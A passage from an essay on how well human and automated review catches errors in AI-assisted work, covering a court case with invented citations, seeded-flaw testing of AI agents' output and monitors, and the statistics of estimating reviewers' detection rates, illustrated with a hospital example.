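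Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which invented citations got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court. The court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out. Both the lawyer and the judge were qualified to spot the problem, and either could have looked up the cases.

The best reply to this objection is that employers can measure whether a check works. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flaws in their AI agents' work and report the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They point out that US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't, and face sanctions if they do badly.

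*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests keeping a complementary record of real defects, noting the severity of each and what kind of human review, if any, the output had received. A hospital with both could learn that its physicians catch most wrong dates but few wrong doses, which a single catch rate would not show.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests probably overstate detection rates, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Scoring individuals also requires a lot of data. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results for each screener and using a large, representative collection of threats. A physician who catches 14 of 20 seeded errors could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. With 140 out of 200, the range narrows to about 63–76%, but collecting that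 many results from one physician could take years.

A hospital can pool results from all its physicians much sooner, and it needs the pooled figure to judge the procedure. If the physicians catch only half of the seeded anticoagulant errors, it would be unfair to blame the one who signed the next wrong dose, because the hospital would already know that its check misses half of these errors. It could give physicians more time for those summaries or have a pharmacist check the dose independently.
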